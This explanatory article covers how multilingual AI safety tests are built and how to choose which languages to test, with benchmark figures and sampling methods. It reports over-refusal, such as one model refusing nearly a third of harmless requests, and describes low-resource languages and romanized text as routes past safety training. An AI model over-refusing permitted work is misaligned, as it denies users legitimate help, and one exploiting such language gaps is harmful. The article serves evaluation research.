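# Extrapolating AI safety results from tested to untested languages

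## Safety tests, languages and the step from tested to untested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can reply in many languages. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner, and then run safety tests to measure how often they refuse such requests. Nearly all safety tests cover English, and some cover ten or twenty languages, but none covers every language in which a model can reply. Anyone who claims that a model is safe for all its users is therefore extrapolating from the languages in which someone measured safety (the tested sample) to all the languages the claim covers (the target population).

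### How a multilingual safety test works

A safety test uses a list of harmful prompts, requests that a safe model should decline. Most such lists were first written in English. To test another language, testers either translate the list or have native speakers write new prompts. Translation keeps the content the same, which makes scores easier to compare across languages. But translated prompts also keep English names and situations, and they miss harms that have no English counterpart, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Prompts written by native speakers cover those harms, but the model then gets different questions in each language, so scores are harder to compare.

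In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) cut the dangerous phrases out of 200 English prompts, translated the harmless text that remained, and filled the gaps with generic harmful terms, local harmful terms (such as an extremist group from the country in question) or harmless terms. This produced about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts, so testers add harmless prompts that look like the harmful ones. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, includes such pairs carried over from an English set. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, and the harmless one is a request for a guide to getting an edge in them.

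The testers put every prompt to the model, and a judge labels each answer. The judge is usually a second language model, since a test in ten languages can produce thousands of answers, and human speakers check some or all of its labels. Two numbers per language come out of this. The failure rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely, so 30 unsafe answers to 200 harmful prompts make 15 percent. Papers often call it the attack success rate. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Neither number means much alone, as four of the models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested show (all figures in percent):

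| Model | Failure rate, original English prompts | Failure rate, translated prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

GPT-OSS hardly ever fails, but it refuses almost a third of the harmless requests. Olmo looks perfect in English but fails on about one in seven translated prompts. Llama does worse in English than in the other languages. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because fluent speakers who reviewed the prompts agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91 percent of the "harmful" ones.

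Akinode and colleagues use the label "deflection" for answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help because the model misses the point of the prompt. Averaged over their models, the failure rate was 15.8 percent in English and 17.2 percent in the African languages, but refusals fell from 78.1 to 62.7 percent and deflections rose from 6.1 to 20.1 percent. The similar failure rates are therefore weak evidence that safety carried over, since in many cases the model had merely failed to understand the prompt. A later model that understands the language better may comply with the same prompt.

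*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that included all of these steps, run by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere. The institutes took about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and produced more than 6,000 new translations. They tested two open models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. A third model graded the answers, and human annotators then checked its grades. The institutes counted acceptable answers, meaning safe and relevant ones, rather than failures. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English.

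The model judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of the answers in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. The disagreements were most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. The institutes used the human verdict where the two differed, which a tester without fluent annotators cannot do.

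### Why safety can differ by language

A model learns languages in pretraining and learns which requests to refuse mostly in later safety training, and both stages favour a few languages. Pretraining requires a vast body of text, which many languages lack. Tajik has more than eight million native speakers, yet the Tajik National Corpus holds only about 58 million words, which Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, describes as small for training a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of languages with plenty of text. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty offered wide multilingual support, but developers reported multilingual safety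 training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) for only five.

A model can learn enough of a language to answer a harmful request without learning to refuse it in that language. Ivanova measured a failure rate of 4.9 percent in English and 92.0 percent in Tajik on one open model.

Some models, however, fail safety tests more often in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages. Twenty-two of them failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Misunderstanding explained little of this, since the researchers audited the Grok answers and found incomprehension in only about 2 percent. It is still reasonable to guess at first that a model will be safest in English, though that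 guess was wrong for about a third of these configurations.

### How few languages the tests cover

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Frontier Model Forum estimates that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of them, or at most about 0.3 percent. Among the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues list, MultiJail and XSafety each have ten languages, LinguaSafe has twelve, and M-ALERT has five, all European and rich in text. Even the 60 languages that Neuwinger and colleagues cover are less than 1 percent of the total. Nobody can test all 7,000 in depth, and the Forum suggests tiers of coverage. Benchmarks also cover a much larger share of people than of languages, since the twelve Indic languages in *IndicSafe* (2026) alone have over 1.2 billion speakers.

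Research papers also focus mostly on English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading society for research on language technology. They read the papers and excluded the 28 percent that concerned something else. Among the rest, papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much attention as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

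They also found that 50.6 percent of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. If a paper never mentions English, readers have no cue that its result comes from only one language, and they extend it to others without noticing. The survey stops at 2024 and leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, and several broad multilingual tests have appeared since, so the balance between languages may now be somewhat better.

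### The extrapolation as an argument

Someone who reasons from a tested sample to a target population relies on four premises, usually without listing them:

1. The tested sample represents the target population.
2. A score means the same thing in each language.
3. Untested languages differ from the tested ones only a little, or in ways that one can predict.
4. The claim matches the evidence. A claim about the average needs evidence about the average, and a claim about every language needs evidence about the weakest.

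Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compares the problem of representation to one in medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. The devices then missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but doctors could not tell from it how the devices would perform on the people it left out. Researchers similarly tend to test the languages that are convenient. The government institutes worked in languages for which they had fluent staff, and Akinode and colleagues kept to the better-resourced African languages, each with more than ten million speakers. These choices are reasonable, but they tilt the sample towards languages with more text and more experts.

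A representative sample is little use if the scores aren't comparable across languages. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single failure rate combines the model's robustness, the prompt's difficulty, the model's general trouble with the language, and how badly a particular prompt translates into that language. The judge distorts the scores further. In *TukaBench*, the main judge agreed with native speakers on about 80 percent of the Swahili answers and 57 percent of the Amharic ones, so a modest difference in score between those two languages could come from the judge alone.

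*IndicSafe* reports 12.8 percent cross-language agreement on identical prompts within South Asia alone, so it is a poor default to assume that untested languages differ only a little from tested ones. Any claim about untested languages needs a justification, and the three candidates are random sampling, a shared mechanism and a measured predictor.

With random sampling, testers draw languages by lot from a list of the whole target population. The untested languages then differ from the tested ones only by chance, and the spread of results among the tested languages indicates how much the result for another language might differ. This works without any theory of how models refuse, but testers must separate uncertainty about the failure rate in each language from uncertainty about how much languages vary. In a small test by Gaikwad, one model failed on 24 percent of 25 prompts in Yoruba, with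 a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.5 to 43.4 percent. More prompts would narrow that interval, but measuring how much languages vary requires testing more languages. In practice, testers choose languages by hand, as the institutes, Akinode and colleagues, and Ivanova all did.

The choice of test languages would matter less if a model used the same safety mechanism in every language. For example, it might convert a request in any language into the same internal representation and use that to determine whether to refuse. Evidence about this process would then support claims about untested languages, provided the process also works in languages the model handles poorly. The early evidence conflicts. Yong and colleagues read the literature up to 2025 as showing that training against toxicity and bias carries over between languages but refusal training does not. Neuwinger and colleagues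 found that their safety training also helped in languages absent from the training data, with gains close to those in the languages it included.

The remaining basis for extrapolation is a predictor that is easy to measure in every language, such as the model's score on ordinary exam questions or the number of tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text) it needs per word. If the predictor tracks the failure rate across the tested languages, one can use it to estimate the rate in the others, as long as the relationship still holds for languages unlike any in the sample. The English failure rate is the easiest predictor to measure, but it does badly. Olmo and GPT-OSS both had failure rates of 0.0 percent in English, yet their rates on translated prompts differed by more than 13 points.

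Even with all this in place, the claim can go further than the evidence supports. Yong and colleagues recalculated older results in ten languages to show how an average hides the weakest language. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT scored higher than Google's PaLM-2 on average (85.6 against 82.2) but lower on the worst language (62.6 against 70.1), so which model ranked higher depended on the measure.

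The best recent models do far better, which makes it easier to read too much into their results. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect safety score of 1.00 in English and across the full set of languages. These results are impressive, but they cover only four languages. For weaker models, comparing the English score with the overall score understates the gap between English and the other languages, because the overall score includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, which puts its average in the other three languages at about 0.49.

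### An invented example: from ten languages to "all languages"

A company tests its model with 500 harmful prompts in each of ten languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Russian, Mandarin, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. Its safety team accurately reports that in these ten languages the average failure rate was 2 percent and the highest was 4 percent. For the launch announcement, somebody shortens this to "a 2 percent failure rate across languages", leaving out which languages were tested, how many there were and the highest rate. A government buyer reads the announcement and writes in the procurement file that the model "is safe in all languages".

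Now suppose that people use the model in 200 languages. In 160 of them, including the ten in the test, the failure rate averages 2 percent. In the other 40, which have little text online and had no part in the safety training, it is 60 percent. Speakers of those 40 make up 1 percent of users. The same test report is then compatible with three very different figures:

- Weighted by users, the failure rate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6 percent.
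- Averaged over languages, it is (160 × 2 + 40 × 60) / 200, or 13.6 percent.
- In the weakest languages it is 60 percent.

The launch announcement is roughly right about users but wrong by a factor of nearly seven about languages, and the note in the procurement file is false. If the company had drawn its ten languages at random from the 200, it would still have had about a one in ten chance of missing all 40 weak ones. It chose languages with plenty of text and customers, so it was almost certain to miss them. Testing 5,000 prompts per language instead of 500 would not have changed that. Gaikwad wants every benchmark release to state which languages it does and does not represent. A list of the ten would at least have let the buyer check whether they included the languages people use when writing to the department.

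## Choosing which languages to test

The company in the example picked its ten test languages because they had plenty of text and customers, so it did not test any of the 40 languages in which its model failed. Testers need a list of languages to choose from and a rule for choosing. A common rule is to divide the list into strata, groups of languages in which a model is likely to behave alike, and test some languages from each. Testers usually define strata by resource tier, script or language family, and each of these criteria has problems when applied to real languages.

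### The list to choose from

Linguistic typologists, who study how the world's languages differ, cannot check a claim about human language against every language, and safety testers have the same problem. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) borrows the typologists' terms. The universe is everything the claim is about, which for a safety claim is the target population. The sampling frame is the list of languages testers can draw from, and the sample is the set they draw.

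A sampling frame, the list of languages a tester draws from, can be far smaller than the full set of languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted the resources of 8,168 languages in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, covers 1,871 languages, but only 210 appear in any of the nine broad benchmarks they counted. Even a random sample from those 210 would exclude the other 7,958.

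To support a claim about all users, testers should choose from a list of the languages in which the model gives usable answers. Developers' lists of supported languages are a poor substitute because, as Massoud and Ahmadi point out, they reflect which languages were present in the training data, not how much data there was or how good the answers are. Testers could build their own list by asking the model a few harmless questions in each candidate language. They would then have to decide how bad the answers can be before they exclude a language. A strict cut-off may exclude languages in which the model understands just enough to answer a harmful request.

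### Resource tier

Most work on low-resource languages goes back to *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes using two counts. The first was the number of labelled datasets (data people have annotated for some task) in the catalogues of two organisations that distribute language data. The second was the number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of unlabelled text.

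| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

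Classes 0 to 2 hold 98 percent of the languages and about 30 percent of the speakers.

The classes are based on how much data a language has, but people often take "low-resource" to describe a language's size or standing. Yoruba, with 47 million speakers and institutional status, is in class 2. Polish, with 40 million speakers, is in class 4, and Belarusian, with only 5.1 million, is in class 3, according to a table by Ivanova. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on low-resource languages to see what the term meant in each. They found four aspects: a language's social and political position, its human and digital resources (such as speakers, experts and devices), artifacts such as datasets and software, and how much say the community has in what developers build.

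Languages in the same class can differ widely in number of speakers and digital support. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. Even so, Cherokee has better digital support.

The amount of text in a language affects whether the model understands a prompt, the supply of experts affects whether anyone can check the translations and grades, and the number of speakers affects how many people a failure can reach. None of these factors shows whether the developer did any safety training in the language, which may matter most.

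The classes are also coarse. Massoud and Ahmadi gave each language a score from 0 to 100 for its presence in text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text. Languages in a higher class nearly always scored higher, but the classes explained only 61 percent of the variation in scores. Scores within class 0 ranged from 0 to 60. About 12 percent of its languages had none of these resources, 41 percent had only grammars or dictionaries, and 47 percent had at least one digital resource. A tester who treats class 0 as one stratum therefore mixes languages that a model has never seen with languages that it may handle passably.

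Newer schemes classify languages by how much text they have on the web. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, argue that the six classes predate modern language models, and they sort languages by the number of words in FineWeb2. Their three lowest tiers end at 5 million, 2 billion and 100 billion words, limits they call indicative. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, calls the definition of a low-resource language "somewhat arbitrary" because new data can appear at any time.

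Safety testers have mostly used a simpler scheme from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MultiJail benchmark. The scheme classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1 percent are high-resource, those with 0.1 to 1 percent are medium-resource, and the rest are low-resource.

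These schemes often classify the same language differently. The table compares the Common Crawl tiers with two other schemes. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, groups the six classes into low (0 to 2), middle (3) and high (4 and 5). *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) sorts languages by how much text they have in FineWeb2 and how well leading models handle them.

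| Language | Six classes, collapsed | Common Crawl share | FineWeb2 and model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | high | middle | middle |
| Korean | high | middle | middle |
| Vietnamese | high | high | middle |
| Thai | middle | middle | middle |
| Bengali | middle | low | middle |

Only Thai gets the same tier in all three schemes. A developer who tests Bengali and reports a good result "in a low-resource language" is correct under only one of them.

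The way data is labelled can also put a language in the wrong tier. Malay scores only 24 out of 100 in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, although its language code covers a group of closely related varieties with some 250 million speakers. Researchers label most of the group's data as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. A model may therefore perform much better in Malay than the amount of data labelled Malay would suggest.

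A language's tier can also depend on the model. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, lists each language's share of the training data for three older models. The PaLM-2 figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Model | French | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.82% | 1.47% | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| Llama 2 | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
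| PaLM-2 | 1.97% | 1.67% | 2.62% | 3.45% |

Applying the Common Crawl cut-offs to these shares makes Chinese high-resource for PaLM-2, medium-resource for Llama 2 and borderline low-resource for GPT-3. French is high-resource for GPT-3 and medium-resource for Llama 2. Grouping languages by their share of a model's own training data is probably better for testing that model, but it makes models harder to compare, and outsiders often lack the figures. Wang and colleagues had to use GPT-3's language shares as a stand-in for ChatGPT's, which were not public.

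### Script and family

Script is harder to use as a stratum than it looks, because many languages have more than one. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and Punjabi speakers mostly use the Gurmukhi script in India and a form of the Arabic script in Pakistan. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes Serbian in its benchmark, but its table of languages doesn't give the script. Resource counts can also hide the difference between scripts. Massoud and Ahmadi drop the script label before they match sources to languages, so both written forms of a language get the same score even if nearly all the text is in one of them.

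Many people who speak Hindi or Arabic romanize it on their phones, typing it in Latin letters and spelling by ear. The Frontier Model Forum lists romanization among the ways to get a harmful request past a safety filter, because a filter that looks for patterns may miss a request that the model can still read. A good result in Hindi in its usual Devanagari script is therefore weak evidence about romanized Hindi. The simplest remedy is to list each pair of language and script separately in the sampling frame, with one entry for Serbian in Cyrillic and another for Serbian in Latin letters.

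Languages that are otherwise nearly the same can also differ in script. Tajik and Farsi speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Farsi in the Arabic script. A model receives quite different characters for almost the same sentence, and what it has learned from Farsi text may not help it much with Tajik.

A model can perform very differently in two related languages, contrary to what testers expect when they stratify by family. Amharic and Arabic are both Semitic, but Arabic has about 300 million speakers and is in class 5, while Amharic has 22 million and is in class 2. Joshi and colleagues cite a test in which a model had to match English sentences with their translations. The model's error rate was 7.8 percent for Arabic and 60.7 percent for Amharic. The two languages also have different scripts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from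 the amount of data.

A well-resourced related language may still help in some cases. Belarusian is close to Russian and shares its script, and in Ivanova's test the model failed in Belarusian far less often than in Tajik or Bashkir. This could be because a related language helps most when it uses the same script, but Belarusian also has more data of its own than the other two, and three languages are too few to separate these explanations.

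Families also differ greatly in size. The Niger-Congo family has more than 1,000 languages, while Basque is a family by itself. Creoles, which grew out of contact between several languages, have no clear place in any family tree. Ploeger and colleagues checked how well family predicts grammar, using Grambank, a database of the grammatical features of 2,467 languages. For 32 percent of the languages, the language with the most similar grammar belonged to another family. Testing one language from each of ten families therefore does not guarantee ten different kinds of grammar.

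### Ways of drawing the sample

Once the frame and any strata are in place, testers have to pick. Typologists distinguish several ways of doing so.

- In random sampling, a lottery decides, and nobody groups the languages first. It needs a fairly large sample, because a small one can easily contain several similar languages. A draw of 20 from all the world's languages, for example, would usually include several from the large Niger-Congo family.
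- In probability sampling, the aim is a set of languages that are as independent of one another as possible, without a tilt towards one family or region. This gets harder as the sample grows, since sooner or later it must include relatives.
- In variety sampling, the aim is to capture as much of the range as possible, including rare and extreme cases.
- In convenience sampling, testers take the languages for which they have data.

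Survey statisticians use "probability sampling" differently, to mean that every member of the frame has a known chance of selection. A lottery meets this definition, but a typologist's hand-picked independent sample does not. The difference matters because the usual formulas for a margin of error depend on those known chances.

Convenience sampling is common even among researchers who say they want variety. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers on language technology that claimed to use a typologically diverse set of languages. The median paper used 11 languages, and four papers didn't name their languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most frequent choices, each in more than 50 papers, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten. One paper based its claim of diversity on English, French and Spanish.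 Many papers gave no reason for their choice, and most of the others described the diversity of the set only after choosing it.

### Choosing languages by their grammar

Ploeger and colleagues propose a method that measures diversity before the choice instead of afterwards. It has three steps.

The researchers describe each language using its entries in Grambank, which cover 195 features. Most features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a language has articles, and the researchers convert the few others into yes-or-no questions. They drop languages that are missing more than a quarter of the answers.

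**Measure the distance between every two languages.** They compare only the features with a known answer for both languages, and they scale the result up to make up for the gaps:

distance = √( (all features ÷ features known for both) × number of features that differ )

Suppose there are 200 features, and two languages both have known answers for 160 of them and differ on 40 of those. The distance between the languages is √(200/160 × 40), or about 7.1. Without the factor of 200/160, languages with many missing answers would look more alike than they are.

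**One method picks languages that are far apart.** It starts with the language that has the largest total distance to all the others, then adds the one furthest from it. After that, the MaxSum version adds the language with the largest sum of distances to those already chosen, and the MaxMin version adds the one whose nearest chosen language is furthest away. Both are shortcuts, since finding the best possible set would take too long.

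Suppose the method has already chosen languages A and B. Language C is at distance 9 from A and 2 from B, and language D is at distance 5 from both. MaxSum adds C, because its distances to A and B total 11 and D's total 10. MaxMin adds D, because the closest chosen language is at distance 5 from D but 2 from C. MaxSum picks extreme languages even when they resemble each other, which suits variety sampling. MaxMin spreads its choices more evenly, which suits probability sampling in the typologists' sense.

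To test whether such samples generalize, the researchers used a task in which models sort Bible verses by topic, because it has data in 1,506 languages. They compared the average score over all the languages with the average over samples of 20. The convenience sample was the 20 languages that appeared most often in papers claiming linguistic diversity. The figures are accuracy in percent, and those for random sampling are averages over ten draws.

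| Model | All languages | Convenience | Random | MaxSum | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R base | 11.0 | 56.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| XLM-R large | 10.1 | 59.7 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 54.6 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 13.9 |

The convenience sample overstated the models' accuracy by a factor of three to six. MaxSum underestimated the true average for every model, so the researchers recommend it for cautious, near-worst-case estimates.

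The case for MaxMin over random sampling is weaker. For the two XLM-R models, the average of ten random draws came closer to the true value than MaxMin did. But a single draw can miss by more than that average, and the results of the draws typically varied by 2 to 4 points. On a translation task with 89 languages, the average over all languages was 32.7 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. The convenience sample gave 46.6, MaxMin 31.5 and random sampling 34.7. Random draws spread across language families also gave 32.7 on average. Most of the gain seems to come from not using a convenience sample, and little from the choice among the other methods.

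These are tests of capability, and nobody has shown that the same samples give good estimates of failure rates. Grambank covers only grammar, so a grammatically diverse sample can still consist entirely of languages with little available text, or of languages that share one script. In the translation test, the researchers kept only languages written in Latin script so that differences in script would not confuse the comparison. MaxSum and MaxMin also select the same languages every time, so there is no random variation from which to calculate a margin of error.

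The frame matters here too. For three of five existing datasets, the researchers found that the language that would add the most diversity was Tariana, from a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon. A safety test in Tariana shows little if the model cannot answer in it at all. The researchers suggest narrowing the frame to languages for which there is a need and annotators are available. Their method also works with any other measure of distance, as they show with geographical distance. Safety testers could measure distance by script or amount of training text, which may be closer to what makes a model fail.

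### What existing benchmarks cover

The researchers behind four well-known safety benchmarks chose their languages in quite different ways.

Deng and colleagues started MultiJail with a pilot in 30 languages, ten from each Common Crawl tier. For the benchmark, they kept three per tier and added English. The high tier has Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the middle tier has Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the low tier has Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The sample is stratified, but they chose the languages within each tier themselves.

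For XSafety, Wang and colleagues chose languages that had many native speakers, because harm could then reach more people, and that current models could chat in. The ten languages were English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, French, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Japanese and German. They include all seven class 5 languages.

Ning and colleagues also used the Common Crawl tiers to choose languages for LinguaSafe, and they wanted to include some that earlier benchmarks had neglected, such as Hungarian and Malay. The high tier has English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech; the middle tier has Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian; and the low tier has only Malay and Bengali.

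Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) present the M-ALERT benchmark in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. It covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They chose languages that automatic judges and translation systems handle well, an approach they call "depth-over-breadth". M-ALERT has about 15,000 prompts per language, compared with 315 in MultiJail.

The next table uses the collapsed version of the six classes for all four sets so that they can be compared. It counts Javanese as a Latin-script language, which is how most people write it today.

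| Benchmark | Languages | High tier | Middle tier | Low tier | Scripts | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| XSafety | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| M-ALERT | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the 37 language slots across the test sets go to low-tier languages, Swahili and Javanese, although that tier holds 98 percent of the languages in the classification. Swahili is the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa in any of the sets, and none of them includes an indigenous language of the Americas. MultiJail and LinguaSafe are fairly diverse in script and family for their size. XSafety is more varied in script than in family, since seven of its ten languages are Indo-European.

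None of the four samples was drawn at random, so anyone who wants to extend the results to other languages has to argue that the choice of languages didn't bias them. That argument is almost impossible to make for M-ALERT, but Friedrich and colleagues wanted precise comparisons among five languages anyway. Results can differ sharply even among these closely related languages. Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to 97 percent of the Spanish prompts about tax crime but only 68 percent of the Italian ones. Spanish and Italian use the same script, belong to the same branch of one language family and both count as high-resource, so stratifying by these traits would not have separated them.

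### Dividing twenty tests among the tiers

Suppose a developer has a frame of 200 usable languages, with 30 in the high tier, 70 in the middle and 100 in the low tier. It can test only 20 of them and wants to estimate the average failure rate over all 200. It will choose languages at random within each tier, but it still has to decide how many to take from each.

Proportional allocation gives each tier the same share of the tests as it has of the languages, which here means 3, 7 and 10 tests. This is easy to defend, but it ignores how much languages within a tier differ. If all high-tier languages had the same failure rate, one test would be enough to find it, and the remaining high-tier tests would be more useful in other tiers.

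Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, takes this into account. It divides the tests in proportion to the size of each stratum times its spread, meaning the standard deviation of the true failure rate among its languages:

tests in a tier = all tests × (languages in the tier × spread in the tier) ÷ (sum of the same product over all tiers)

Say the spreads are 2, 5 and 15 percentage points.

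| Tier | Languages | Spread | Languages × spread | Proportional | Neyman, exact | Neyman, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 2 | 60 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Middle | 70 | 5 | 350 | 7 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Low | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 10 | 15.7 | 15 |

Ordinary rounding would give 21 tests, one too many, so the low tier gets one fewer. It still gets three quarters of the tests, compared with about a twentieth of the places in the four benchmarks above.

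If the test measures each language's rate without error, the standard error of the estimated average (roughly, how far it typically lies from the true one) is 2.3 points under proportional allocation and 2.0 under Neyman allocation. With proportional allocation, the developer would need to test about 27 languages to reach 2.0. A single high-tier language can't show how much rates vary within that tier, so it is wise to test at least two. This barely affects precision, since an allocation of 2, 4 and 14 has almost the same standard error as 1, 4 and 15.

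But the developer must know the spreads before it has tested anything. It could borrow them from an existing benchmark, but the borrowed spreads can be very inaccurate. Ning and colleagues report a vulnerability score for each language in LinguaSafe, where a lower score is safer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the spread is 6.8 points among the five high-tier languages and 9.9 among the five middle-tier ones, whose scores range from 5.9 in Thai to 28.3 in Hungarian. The spread is only 1.8 in the low tier, because its two languages happen to have similar scores, 24.0 and 26.6.

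Neyman allocation with these figures gives 4 tests to the high tier, 13 to the middle and 3 to the low. If the true spreads are still 2, 5 and 15, the standard error rises to 4.3 points, nearly twice that of proportional allocation. The low tier makes up half the frame but gets only 3 tests because two languages happened to give too small an estimate of its spread.

A pilot is a better source if it is large enough. MultiJail's pilot covered ten languages per tier but used only 15 prompts. If a model's true failure rate in a language is 50 percent, a 15-prompt result would vary by about 13 points by chance, nearly as much as the assumed spread of the whole low tier. The developer would mistake this noise for differences between languages. With 500 prompts, the noise falls to about 2 points. The developer could test three or four languages per tier with 500 prompts each, estimate the spreads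 and use them to allocate the remaining tests. Without a usable pilot, proportional allocation is safer because a bad guess about the spreads can't leave a large tier with too few tests.

Small languages can also cost more to test, because finding translators and graders can take much longer. The standard correction divides each tier's weight by the square root of its cost per language, so if a low-tier language costs four times as much as the others, the low tier's weight falls by half. In the example, the low tier would still get well over half of the tests.

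The choices above are meant to support a claim about the average across languages. A developer that cares most about the number of people affected, or about the language with the worst safety results, would divide the tests differently.

### The Frontier Model Forum's coverage tiers

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme of its own in July 2026, for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. It has three tiers of coverage:

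1. "Full capability" for a set of high-priority languages. The criteria are number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, variety of families and scripts, and availability of resources.
2. "Basic capability" for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted investment in research.

For jailbreaks and other deliberate attacks, the Forum wants a lower threshold for including a language, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it. It also asks developers to document the trade-offs they make and to report results separately by language, and by dialect or script where relevant.

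The proposal is right that a language with few users can still matter for security. It also rightly counts dialect, script and language mixing as part of coverage; most benchmarks' language tables omit these.

Two companies could follow the Forum's guidance faithfully and still test very different languages. The Forum doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier or set a cut-off for any criterion. The criteria can also conflict, and the Forum does not rank them. Yoruba, for example, has a strong claim to the top tier because it has many speakers, but its claim is weakened by its limited resources, since the top tier favours languages with more resources available. Yet the Forum's general advice on coverage names low-resource status as a factor to take into account. Companies may also have to judge the presence of likely attackers from confidential information, in which case outsiders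 cannot check the choice of languages.

The minimum safety floor is the vaguest part. The Forum does not say what failure rate would meet it, or whether a developer must test every language in the third tier or only some. A developer that tests only some needs a way to choose them and a reason to believe that the rest are similar. Choosing them at random would at least provide a basis for estimating the failure rate in the rest, but the brief does not mention this.

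The Forum's tiers put the most effort into major languages, while Neyman allocation puts most of the tests into minor ones. The two can still be combined, because the Forum is mainly concerned with how deeply to test a language and Neyman allocation with how many languages to test in each group. A developer could run its full set of tests in a few major languages and a shorter set in a larger random sample of minor ones.

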